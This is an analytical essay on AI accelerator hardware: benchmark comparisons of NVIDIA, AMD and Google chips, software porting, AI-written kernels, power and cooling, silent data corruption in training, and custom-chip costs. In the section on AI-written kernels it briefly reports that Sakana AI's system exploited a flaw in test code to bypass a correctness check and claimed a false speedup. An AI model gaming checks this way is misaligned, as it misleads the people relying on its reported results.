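NVIDIA's platform was the only one with results on every test in the November 2026 round of MLPerf Training, according to the company's own report, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026). Quadrupling the number of Rubin GPUs from 256 to 1,024 cut the time to train DeepSeek-V3 to the target from 16 minutes to about four. Scaling like this depends on software as much as hardware, because thousands of chips have to exchange data without waiting for each other. AMD's largest entry in the previous round, in June, still used only eight GPUs, according to *MLPerf Training v6.0* (Schilling, 2026). Google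 (2026) published ten results in November, on Ironwood TPUs and on the NVIDIA GPUs in its cloud.

AMD does much better in inference. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that in September a cluster of 512 MI355X GPUs had the highest total output on DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA's GB300 and GB200 entries used 288 GPUs, so AMD's win is partly due to its larger cluster. On GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, the GB300 led among systems with 8 and 72 GPUs, while on the older Llama 2 70B AMD beat the GB200. NVIDIA also raised its results by up to 1.6 times since the April round through software alone, and an update like that can erase a 20 or 30% lead between rival chips.

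Google entered no results for its Ironwood TPU in the April MLPerf inference round, as Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* noted.

A newer MLPerf test of AI agents suggests how much software can differ even between two generations of one company's chips. Koparkar gives provisional figures for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, at a minimum of 50 tokens per second for each user. NVIDIA's Rubin produced 41,414 tokens per second on 32 GPUs, while its GB300 produced 2,210 on 48, so Rubin produced 28 times as many per GPU. Rubin has less than four times the GB300's memory bandwidth and 4-bit arithmetic speed. A fixed speed requirement exaggerates hardware differences because the slower chip has to use much smaller batches, but NVIDIA probably also had not yet tuned this model well for the GB300.

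### InferenceX

InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's benchmark, is better suited to separating hardware from software because it tests the same chips with several serving engines. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes the finished AgentX workload, which draws on 393 coding sessions. The model and traffic stay the same, but the engine, the number of chips, the way the model is divided and the use of speculative decoding can vary. Most configurations follow the public instructions for vLLM and SGLang, so that the benchmark measures the performance an ordinary customer would get.

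The results for August 2026 compare AMD's MI355X with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. ATOM is AMD's own serving engine, and TensorRT-LLM is NVIDIA's.

| Model | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | SGLang on both | NVIDIA over 20 times better at 90 tokens per second per user |
| GLM 5.3 | SGLang on both | NVIDIA up to 5 times cheaper per token at 150 tokens per second per user |
| GLM 5.3 | ATOM against SGLang and TensorRT-LLM | AMD ahead per dollar on part of the range |
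| Kimi K3 | ATOM against vLLM | AMD ahead per dollar for responses that take 40–60 seconds |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SGLang against vLLM | Level per dollar until 21 August, then NVIDIA ahead |

The two GLM rows show the effect of software most clearly, because both use the same AMD chip and the same model. With SGLang, Quilici and colleagues calculate that NVIDIA would be cheaper at that speed even if AMD's chips were free. With ATOM, AMD sometimes beats NVIDIA. The hardware is therefore good enough to compete, and SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* also attributes the gap to software. But most AI laboratories don't want to run ATOM because it lacks many features. AMD's best results are of limited use to them until its engineers move the improvements into vLLM and SGLang.

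Some of the gaps are small and specific. When a conversation's cache outgrows HBM, the engine can move part of it to the host's memory. Until version 7.14, ROCm had no function for copying many pieces in one batch, so on AMD's GPUs vLLM had to copy them one at a time. Quilici and colleagues also say that AMD's managers had rewarded tuning for short, single requests, which left long conversations slow.

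NVIDIA's software has gaps too. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at 4 bits take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly all of the memory in a server with eight B200s. Eight of AMD's MI355Xs have 2.3 terabytes. Operators therefore have to spread the model over several B200 servers, and vLLM's method for doing that did not work with speculative decoding until shortly before SemiAnalysis published *Kimi K3 on AgentX* in August. As a result, the B200 lost badly to AMD for a time. NVIDIA's older Hopper GPUs still do poorly on this model because nobody has written the kernels they need, according to the report. Even with CUDA, programmers have to work on each combination of model and chip to make it fast, and NVIDIA's newest GPUs usually get that work first.

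AMD objects to how NVIDIA has used these benchmarks. NVIDIA's headline comparison set a GB300 using 4-bit numbers and speculative decoding against older GPUs using 8-bit numbers. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) argues that the company's MI355X often matches or beats the GB300 when both run in the same mode. The objection is fair, but a customer may still prefer the company whose faster modes already work.

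### What porting takes

The largest AI developers have already shown that they can leave CUDA. Google runs every generation of Gemini on TPUs. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, mainly for training. Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium and NVIDIA's GPUs. OpenAI has also turned to AMD and Cerebras.

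Ibarra and colleagues also published the first outside measurements of Ironwood. Running Qwen3.5 397B at 8 bits, with each user receiving 20 tokens per second, Ironwood produced 9,364 tokens per second per chip and NVIDIA's B200 produced 8,903 with the same serving method. The chips' peak 8-bit rates are within about 3% of each other, so in this case Google's software used its chip about as efficiently as NVIDIA's did. At most higher speeds per user, Ironwood produced fewer tokens per second than the B200, though it often still cost less per token. The comparison also left out running prefill and decode on separate servers, which NVIDIA's public software does well but the public TPU software does not yet.

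Getting one model to that point took hundreds of engineering hours. The engineers found, for instance, that the software was using separate steps to collect two small lists from all the chips, one showing which experts each token needed and the other how much weight to give each expert. Combining the steps saved about 80 microseconds per layer in a test on DeepSeek-V3, or 4.6 milliseconds over its 58 mixture-of-experts layers. Most of the Pallas kernels should carry over to other models and to TorchTPU, so the next port should take less work. Google plans to add Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3.

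This was also the third attempt at running vLLM on TPUs. The first used PyTorch/XLA, and the second translated PyTorch models into JAX, Google's framework. TorchTPU was still in private testing in September 2026, with an open-source release planned for October. In November 2025, SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* had argued that to seriously challenge CUDA, Google also needed to open the source code of its TPU compiler, its runtime and the software that links several pods. Without the compiler's source code, outside programmers can't easily fix its faults.

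In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described how a bug in the TPU version of XLA had made some Claude models give worse answers. Some parts of the program compared the probabilities of the next token at 16 bits and others at 32, and an approximate sorting step sometimes dropped the most likely token. Ordinary tests missed the bug, partly because whether it appeared depended on batch size and other settings. A company that serves one model on three kinds of chip has to check each one for errors like this.

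### Kernels written by AI

If AI systems can write fast kernels cheaply, the shortage of programmers who know AMD's or Google's chips will matter much less. Early results were poor. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could speed up 250 pieces of PyTorch code, and the best ones beat PyTorch in fewer than 20% of cases. In the same month, the Japanese company Sakana AI claimed that its system had produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch. Outsiders soon found that one with a claimed 150-fold speedup was three times slower. Sakana admitted that its system had exploited a flaw in the test code to bypass the correctness check.

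Later systems did better. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sped up a Pallas kernel for matrix multiplication by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The gain was modest, but experts had already tuned the code, and Google put the faster version to use. *CUDA Agent* (2026), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, beat PyTorch's compiler on more than 90% of the KernelBench tasks.

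Success at generating code for NVIDIA's GPUs alone could strengthen CUDA's position, since AI models have been trained on far more CUDA code than code for any other chip. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) is more relevant to switching because it covers three platforms, including Meta's own MTIA chips. The system wrote 160 basic PyTorch operations for each platform, and all 480 versions passed their correctness tests. Meta says the system cut development time from weeks to hours.

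But kernels are only part of the problem. Many of the largest recent gains on AgentX came from the software that routes requests and manages the cache. One change to SGLang's scheduling raised output by 141%, although users waited longer for the first token. Such improvements can often help every chip the engine supports, which weakens NVIDIA's lead. But errors in this software are hard to spot. Before one fix, SGLang could put cached data in the wrong place when prefill and decode servers divided the model differently, and the model found only 2 of 128 facts hidden in a long text. A speed test alone would have missed this, whether a person or an AI system had written the code.

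### What would show that the tie has loosened

Software now ties a company only weakly to one chip if it can afford its own kernel team, and much more strongly if it relies on public software. The best test is therefore how well each chip runs a large open-weight model with an unusual design soon after its release. Ibarra and colleagues say that vLLM and SGLang concentrate on NVIDIA for release day, with passable support for AMD. CUDA would no longer be a strong reason to buy NVIDIA for inference if AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs reached about the same share of their peak rates as NVIDIA's within a week. They would have to do this on the unmodified public engines, without special help from the chipmaker, and for several models in a row, because leads on a single model can reverse overnight.

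For training, the equivalent would be a run on thousands of AMD GPUs or TPUs by a customer that had used only NVIDIA, with a public account of how many engineers worked on the move and for how long.

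## Power, heat and silent errors

Good software keeps more of a chip's arithmetic units busy, and busy units use more power. Most of this power goes into switching. Whenever a wire changes between 0 and 1, the chip charges or discharges a small capacitance, so the dynamic power is:

power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Activity is the share of the capacitance that the chip charges in an average clock cycle. A slower chip can usually run at a lower voltage, so slowing down saves a lot of power. Cutting both voltage and frequency by 20% roughly halves the power (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

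Until about 2005, voltage fell as transistors shrank. A typical new process cut capacitance and voltage by about 30% each and raised the frequency by about 40%, which halved the power per transistor. Twice as many transistors fitted in the same area, so power per square millimetre stayed constant. Then voltage stalled near 1 volt, because transistors designed for lower voltages leak too much current when they are off. At constant voltage, the same shrink doubles power per square millimetre, or raises it by 40% if the frequency doesn't change. Horowitz (2014) concluded that power had replaced the number of transistors as the main limit on performance, and that further gains would need specialised compute engines.

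### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

Horowitz's talk is still the usual source for the energy of individual operations, although its figures are for a 45 nm process from around 2008. Google's engineers published newer ones in their 2021 paper on the TPU v4i:

| Operation | 45 nm | 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 pJ | 0.34 pJ |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 pJ | 1.3 pJ |
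| Read 64 bits from 8 KB of SRAM | 10 pJ | 7.5 pJ |
| Read 64 bits from 1 MB of SRAM | 100 pJ | 14 pJ |
| Read 64 bits from ordinary DRAM | 1,300–2,600 pJ | 1,300 pJ |
| Read 64 bits from HBM | – | 250–450 pJ |

At 7 nm, fetching one 16-bit weight from HBM takes 60 to 110 picojoules, while a 16-bit multiply-add takes about 0.5. The chip has to use each weight roughly 125 to 225 times before the arithmetic uses as much energy as the fetch. That range includes the batch size of 206 that an H200 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy, so small batches waste energy as well as time.

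Nearly all the energy used to read a bit from memory goes into moving it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the energy needed to store a bit in DRAM at 10 femtojoules, while reading one from HBM takes about 4,000 to 7,000. If Rubin's HBM4 also needs 4,000 femtojoules per bit, reading at the full 19.2 terabytes per second takes about 600 watts. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) concluded that memory accesses limit how low the energy per operation can go, and that very efficient arithmetic helps only if the DRAM is mostly idle.

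### Operations per joule

NVIDIA's specification gives no TDP for Rubin, but the company lists 40,000 of the GPUs for a 100-megawatt data centre. That is 2,500 watts per GPU, including a share of the power for host CPUs, switches and cooling. For a fairer comparison, the table lists the H100 and B200 twice, once for the chip alone and once with a share of the power for an eight-GPU server. Efficiency is in trillions of operations per joule at the dense peak rate.

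| Chip | Power | What the power covers | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | Chip | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| B200 | 1,000 W | Chip | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| TPU v3 | 262 W | Chip, highest measured | 0.5 | – | – |
| TPU v4 | 192 W | Chip, highest measured | 1.4 | – | – |
| Trainium2 | about 500 W | Chip, SemiAnalysis estimate | 1.3 | 2.6 | – |
| H100 | 1,275 W | Share of server | 0.8 | 1.6 | – |
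| B200 | 1,790 W | Share of server | 1.3 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Rubin | 2,500 W | Share of data centre | 1.6 | 7.0 | 14.0 |

Operations per joule rose about ninefold from the H100 at 8 bits to Rubin at 4 bits. Halving the length of the numbers accounts for a factor of two. Another factor of 2.2 comes from Rubin's emphasis on short formats, since its 8-bit rate is 4.4 times its 16-bit rate, while the H100's is twice. The remaining factor of about 2.1 is the gain at 16 bits, which comes from the manufacturing process and the rest of the design.

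Those two are hard to separate. TSMC advertises roughly a third less power for its 3 nm process than for 5 nm at the same speed, which would allow 1.5 times as many operations per joule. But the B200 uses nearly the same process as the H100 and still does 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule. Each of its two dies does slightly more arithmetic than an H100 and uses about 500 watts instead of 700, including its share of the memory's power. The two factors multiply to more than 2.1, partly because Rubin's figure also includes the building's power use.

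NVIDIA projects that Rubin will generate up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200. In the table, Rubin's peak 4-bit arithmetic per watt is only 2.8 times that of the B200, and its memory bandwidth per watt is 1.7 times as high. Much of the projected gain must therefore come from software, communication and the choice of workload and speed per user.

The 16-bit efficiency of TPUs roughly tripled from v3 to v4, as Google moved from 16 nm to 7 nm and kept the same number format. The published specifications of Trainium3 and the newest TPUs don't list a TDP. ServeTheHome reports that the TPU 8t has about twice Ironwood's performance per watt and links this to training partly in 4 bits, which Ironwood can't speed up. The shorter format could account for much of the gain.

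### From air to water

Nearly all the power a chip uses leaves it as heat. An H100 gives off 700 watts, mostly through a die of 8.1 square centimetres, or about 86 watts per square centimetre. A 2,000-watt kitchen hotplate 20 centimetres across gives off about 6 watts per square centimetre. If 1,800 of Rubin's 2,500 watts go to the package, two dies of about 8 square centimetres each would have to give off roughly 110 watts per square centimetre.

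If the silicon must stay below 85 °C and the room air is at 35 °C, the chip can be at most 50 °C warmer than the air. The cooler for a 700-watt H100 can therefore allow 50 ÷ 700 = 0.07 °C of warming per watt, which a large heatsink with strong fans can manage. At 1,800 watts, the limit is 0.028 °C per watt, and a heatsink that met it would take up far too much of the rack.

Cooling the whole rack is an even bigger problem. The 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack draw up to 180 kilowatts. If the coolant warms by 15 °C, removing that heat takes 10 cubic metres of air or about 3 litres of water per second. Spreading the GPUs over more racks would help, but NVLink's copper connections work only over very short distances. Google now cools even the optical components in its TPU 8t trays with liquid.

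Temperature affects speed too. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its largest Llama 3 model, reports that throughput varied by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs adjusted their voltage and frequency in the midday heat. Chips also wear out faster when hot. Google's engineers use the rule that wear doubles with every 10 to 15 °C rise, so a chip that runs 20 °C cooler should age 2.5 to 4 times more slowly.

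### Wrong results without a warning

Some worn or defective chips stop working, so the operator knows to replace them. Others keep running but occasionally return a wrong number, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Resilient AI*, a set of slides from Meta, Rabinovitsj gives the example of a processor that computed 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0, when the answer is about 156. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes how errors in CPUs made rows disappear from a database.

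Govindaraju (2021) described similar faults at Google in *Cores that don't count* and called the affected processor cores "mercurial". These cores had passed the manufacturer's tests, and a small change to a program could make their errors much more or less frequent. tianpan.co's *When the Hardware Lies* (2026) cites a rate of about one fault per thousand devices from a study of more than a million CPUs at Meta.

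Thin voltage margins are one cause of silent errors. A circuit has to finish each calculation before the next clock cycle, and it works more slowly at lower voltage. Because power rises with the square of the voltage, designers leave as little spare voltage as they can. A slightly weak circuit may then finish too late only at certain temperatures or with certain numbers, and a factory test that doesn't try those conditions won't find the fault.

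Ageing is another cause, and possibly a bigger one. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the training clusters of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Tests before deployment had caught only 25% of the faults, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. The manufacturer's analysis pointed to electrical stress that gradually changes the circuits' resistance. Some GPUs made an error every time engineers repeated the same work, and others only about once in 100 million attempts.

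### How often training goes wrong

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, the job stopped 466 times, of which 47 were planned. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) has newer figures from a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs:

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3 405B | Later job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| HBM | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
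| SRAM on the GPU | 19 (5%) | 8 (1%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%), with other numerical errors |
| All causes | 419 | about 680 |

Meta's table attributes 30.1% of the interruptions in the Llama 3 job to faulty GPUs, and Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* repeats that figure, but 148 of 419 interruptions is 35.3%. Correcting the error raises the share for all GPU problems from the published 58.7% to 64%.

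Interruptions fell from about 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day in the Llama 3 job to 2.3 in the later one. Meta credits its removal of malfunctioning GPUs for much of the drop in GPU faults. Silent errors became more prominent. Software usually found and removed servers with other faults, but numerical errors often needed manual investigation.

These counts include only errors that somebody noticed. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, checked calculations continuously during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. They found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, and only three had caused a visible failure. At that rate, one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a cluster the size of Llama 3's would have an incident every five days. Meta recorded one every nine days, and Google has estimated one every week or two for its Gemini models.

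### What the errors do to a model

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) had access to 15 servers that a cloud company had withdrawn because of silent errors. They trained the same model on a faulty server and a healthy one, using software that gives identical results on healthy hardware, so any difference came from the fault.

The worst server got up to 2.9% of the numbers wrong in one type of layer. Even so, the error in the gradients never exceeded 5.1% of their size, and the loss curves matched the healthy server's. The weights slowly drifted away from the healthy server's, but that does not necessarily make a model worse. Most of the faulty servers also produced about the same test scores as healthy hardware when used to fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model. On one server, however, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the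 model's accuracy on a reading test was 0%, compared with 91% on healthy hardware.

This is good evidence that models tolerate many hardware errors, but each run used a single server and was short compared with a real pre-training run. Measuring the errors also slowed the chips, which made some errors rarer.

Watching the loss is a weak safeguard against silent errors. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately injected errors and found that those in attention's queries and keys did the most lasting damage, though they barely moved the loss at first. Checking for impossible values would also miss most silent errors. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, and only 1% of the silent errors produced infinity or "not a number", the code for an undefined result.

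### Error-correcting memory and idle-time tests

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits with each piece of data. A common version adds 8 bits to every 64, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. ECC protects data only while it is in memory, so if an arithmetic unit computes 51 instead of 50, ECC preserves the 51. Zheng and colleagues found no relation between ECC error counts and silent errors. Lei and colleagues found a flipped bit in HBM that ECC should have caught but didn't.

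Tests can find faulty arithmetic units, but running them usually takes a machine out of service. Google's eighth-generation TPUs can test parts of the chip during idle cycles, so the tests take little time from other work. A test still covers only the numbers and instructions its designers chose. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's full diagnostics, which take hours, on eight faulty machines and detected faults in two. All eight had passed stress tests before deployment, so their faults were unusually hard to detect. One GPU passed every test after a reboot, but its fault returned a month later.

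### Repeating the calculation

Running everything twice on different chips would catch almost any error, but it would halve the cluster's capacity. Ma and colleagues suggest adding one spare group of chips that repeats the work of a different group at each step. With 100 groups, this requires about 1% more hardware, but the spare group checks each of the others only once every 100 steps and could miss a rare error.

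Another option is to repeat work only after something looks wrong. ByteDance's system reruns the last steps from a checkpoint, using the same data, on two sets of GPUs and compares the results. Zheng and colleagues put the overhead below 4% and the time to resume training at under an hour. Engineers had previously spent days or weeks looking for software bugs. But the system runs only after an alarm, so it can't help with errors that nobody notices.

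Developers already recompute some intermediate results to save memory, and Lei and colleagues found that this repeated work can be used to detect errors with less overhead. The software can keep a short fingerprint of each result and check that both calculations match to the last bit. This caught 12 of the 18 incidents at ByteDance, but it doesn't cover operations that training performs only once.

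### Checksums on matrix products

A checksum tests a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Sum | 62 | 72 | |

The chip can also get the row sums without using the product. It adds up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplies A by those two numbers to get 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty unit returns 51 instead of 50, the second row of the product adds up to 94 instead of 93, and the check fails. The same check on the columns finds that the second column adds up to 73 instead of 72. The two checks together show which number is wrong and by how much.

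When multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, checking the rows adds about 0.02% to the number of operations. The software also has to copy and store data, so the slowdown in tests at ByteDance was up to 2.1% with row checksums and 2.6% with both kinds, including the fingerprints. Row checksums miss errors that cancel out, such as one number in a row that is 1 too high and another that is 1 too low.

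Rounding is a bigger difficulty. In BF16, the two ways of computing a sum rarely agree exactly, so the software has to ignore small differences, some of which may come from real errors. Ma and colleagues concluded that checksums could not detect errors reliably. Lei and colleagues got much better results by adding up the FP32 totals inside the matrix unit before the chip rounds them to BF16. Checksums on the rounded results were as reliable only when the errors were about 10,000 times as large. Integers avoid the rounding problem, as *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) points out, but a fault in the checking code can still raise a false alarm.

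Attention has its own checksum. In the backward pass, the chip uses the softmax fractions to divide each output's gradient among the values. These fractions add up to one for each query, so the sum of the value gradients must equal the sum of the output gradients. Comparing the two sums takes very little arithmetic and also checks some of the earlier steps.

### How much checking belongs in hardware?

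The argument for more error checking in hardware is that software often can't access the values it needs to check. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) notes that most matrix multiplications in training run in the chipmakers' closed libraries, which outsiders can't modify. A customer without engineers to write its own kernels therefore can't copy ByteDance's method. Meta (2025) also warns that accelerators may be less reliable than CPUs, partly because they report so little about their own condition. Adding a checksum column to a 256 by 256 systolic array would take about 0.4% more cells, plus circuits to compare the sums, and would protect every program that used the array.

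However, every buyer would pay for the extra circuits, including those whose work tolerates errors. The circuits would also cover only one part of the chip, and ByteDance's faults also appeared in HBM and in normalisation. Software can check more kinds of operation, and its owner can change how often it checks. In production, ByteDance checksummed only a sample of its matrix multiplications and kept the total overhead at 0.86%.

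At one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, that overhead comes to about 17,000 GPU-hours per incident found. On a job with 10,000 GPUs, the checks save more time than they use if an undetected error would waste more than 1.7 hours on average. Many silent errors do no measurable harm, but one that ruins several days of training wastes as much GPU time as the checks use to find dozens of errors. Large developers therefore have good reason to run such checks now, without waiting for new chips. Chipmakers could probably help most by providing access to the FP32 totals through their standard libraries, so that smaller customers could run the same checks.

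## What a custom chip costs and when it pays

A company that designs its own chip can choose which error checks to build in, but it has to pay for the design, the masks and much of the software before the first chip does any useful work. Engineers call this the non-recurring engineering (NRE) cost because it stays the same whether the company makes a thousand chips or a million.

### From workload to working chip

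The steps overlap, but they start in roughly this order:

1. Engineers measure the models the chip will run and guess what will replace them in a few years.
2. Architects choose the sizes of the matrix engines, memory and links, and try them out in a simulator.
3. Logic designers describe every circuit in a hardware language. The result, called RTL (register-transfer level), states what each circuit does in each clock cycle.
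4. Verification engineers run huge numbers of tests on the RTL, because a mistake is far cheaper to fix in code than in silicon.
5. Physical designers turn the logic into a layout, placing the blocks and wiring them so that every signal arrives in time.
6. At tape-out, the company sends the layout to the foundry, which makes the masks and prints the first wafers.
7. Engineers test the first chips and usually find faults. A corrected version, or re-spin, needs new masks and months more in the factory.
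8. The foundry or a packaging company joins the dies to the HBM, and the designer tests complete boards and racks.
9. Programmers write the compiler and kernels, ideally starting on the simulator long before the chip exists.

Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* says that custom AI chips normally take several years. OpenAI (2026) says its first chip, Jalapeño, went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which covers roughly steps 3 to 5. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from hiring the team in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. A re-spin with about 25% better performance per watt was in the factory in August 2026, and most of the planned output is due at the end of 2027. Even this very fast project takes more than three years from first hire to large volume.

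### The published cost estimates

Most published figures for design cost come from one research firm, International Business Strategies (IBS), and they differ slightly. ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* gives maximums from an IBS survey of $590 million for a 3 nm chip and $416 million for a 5 nm chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond* cites IBS figures of $650 million and $436 million for the same two nodes.

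IBS later estimated that a large 2 nm chip costs $725 million to design. Software accounts for about $314 million of that and verification for $154 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* adds that the total is for a company with no earlier designs to reuse. Google, on its eighth generation of TPUs, should pay much less to design each new one. An accelerator also repeats the same core many times, which probably makes it cheaper to design than a phone processor with dozens of different blocks.

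Masks are a small part of the cost. SemiAnalysis put a full set at more than $10 million for 7 nm and expected about $40 million at 3 nm, around 6% of the IBS total. The months of delay from a re-spin usually do more harm than the price of the new masks.

### Who does the work and who gets paid

Few cloud companies do all nine steps themselves. Google designs the TPU's architecture, and Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design, places the orders with TSMC and sells Google the finished chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates chip sales, puts Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at about 60%, with a plausible range of 50–65%. A chip that costs $5,000 to make then sells for:

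5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $12,500

Epoch's median estimate for Ironwood is $12,000. A margin of about $7,000 per chip comes to $7 billion on a million chips, more than ten times the IBS design cost. For a large buyer, the partner's margin therefore matters much more than NRE.

Google has brought in MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone processors, as a second partner. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) says Google wants to split up the work to avoid a 15–20% markup in Broadcom's all-in-one service. A 60% margin means a 150% markup, so Counterpoint must be counting only part of what Broadcom earns or estimating it very differently. MediaTek expects its first AI accelerator to enter production in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026).

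Amazon keeps more of the work in-house. Its subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs Trainium3's logic, licenses the circuits for the external links from Synopsys and pays the Taiwanese company Alchip for the physical and package design. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) describes two versions of the chip with separate mask sets. Alchip buys the components for one version, and Annapurna buys them directly for the other, which makes up most of the volume and earns Alchip less. A second mask set at $40 million adds only $40 per chip over a million chips, so even a small discount would pay for it.

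All these companies depend on the same few suppliers for manufacturing and memory. TSMC makes the dies and does most of the advanced packaging, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. A company that designs its own chip still has to pay for memory, which Epoch AI estimates rose from 52% to 63% of component spending on AI chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon between early 2024 and late 2025.

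### The break-even volume

In the simplest case, a custom chip pays for itself once the number of chips exceeds NRE divided by the saving on each one. The saving depends on how much work the custom chip does and on the cost of the rack around it:

break-even volume = (NRE + extra software) ÷ [r × (G + S) − (C + S)]

Here G is the price of a GPU, C is the price of the custom chip, S is the cost per chip of the rest of the rack, and r is the number of GPUs that one custom chip replaces. If r is 0.5, the company needs two custom chips, and two places in a rack, to replace one GPU.

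Epoch's figures suggest that a Blackwell GPU in a rack costs about $35,000, a chip like Ironwood about $12,000, and the rest of the rack about $10,000 per chip. With an NRE of $650 million and r = 1, each custom chip saves $45,000 − $22,000 = $23,000, so the break-even volume is about 28,000 chips. If supporting new models cost another $400 million over the chip's life (an illustrative figure), the break-even volume would rise to about 46,000.

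A delay hurts because the custom chip then has to compete with a better GPU. From the H100 to the B200, the 16-bit rate rose 2.3-fold in two years, while the price rose about 1.4-fold, from $25,000 to $35,000. Performance per dollar therefore improved by about 27% a year. The right-hand columns below divide the value of the GPUs and rack space replaced by 1.27 and add $150 million for another year of salaries, which is also illustrative:

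| GPUs replaced by one chip | Saving per chip, on time | Break-even volume | Saving per chip, a year late | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $23,000 | 28,000 | $13,400 | 60,000 |
| 0.8 | $14,000 | 46,000 | $6,300 | 126,000 |
| 0.6 | $5,000 | 130,000 | −$700 | never |

The delay also reduces the number of custom chips the company needs, because it has to buy GPUs in the meantime. Some projects also fail, and if only half produce a usable chip, each success has to cover two NREs, which raises the first figure from 28,000 to 57,000.

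The GPU's price is the least reliable number in the calculation. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* implies that NVIDIA could sell a B200 for $12,000 and still keep a gross margin of 47% on the chip. At that price, a custom chip of equal speed would never recover its NRE. But NVIDIA probably wouldn't cut its price that far unless customers had alternatives, so a credible custom chip can lower the price its owner pays for the GPUs it still buys.

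### Buying and designing

A GPU buyer gets a new generation every year or two without paying for the failures, and shares the development cost with all the other buyers. An NRE of $650 million works out to $13,000 per chip over 50,000 chips, but only about $220 over the 3 million Blackwell GPUs that NVIDIA says it shipped outside China by October 2025. NVIDIA spends far more than $650 million on a generation, but pooling demand still reduces each buyer's share of the cost.

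GPUs are also easier to resell, since almost anyone can run them. If a $35,000 GPU sold for $7,000 after four years and the custom chip sold for nothing, the saving per chip would fall to $16,000 and the break-even volume would rise to about 41,000. A cloud company can avoid some of this loss by renting out its old chips.

The best argument for designing a custom chip is NVIDIA's margin, which Epoch AI puts at about 80% on the B200. Security of supply is a weaker argument. A company with its own chip no longer depends on how NVIDIA allocates GPUs, but it still has to compete for packaging, and Epoch AI assumes that NVIDIA takes 63–70% of TSMC's capacity for the type these chips use. A chip that suits its owner's work also raises r, and the table suggests that raising r from 0.6 to 0.8 is worth more than halving the NRE.

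### What the large programmes have achieved

Google is far past break-even. Epoch estimates that it spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. Most TPUs made that year cost $4,100–6,000 each, so this bought 2 to 3 million chips. Outside customers now add to the volume. CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* reports that Anthropic signed two deals with Broadcom, worth $10 billion and $11 billion.

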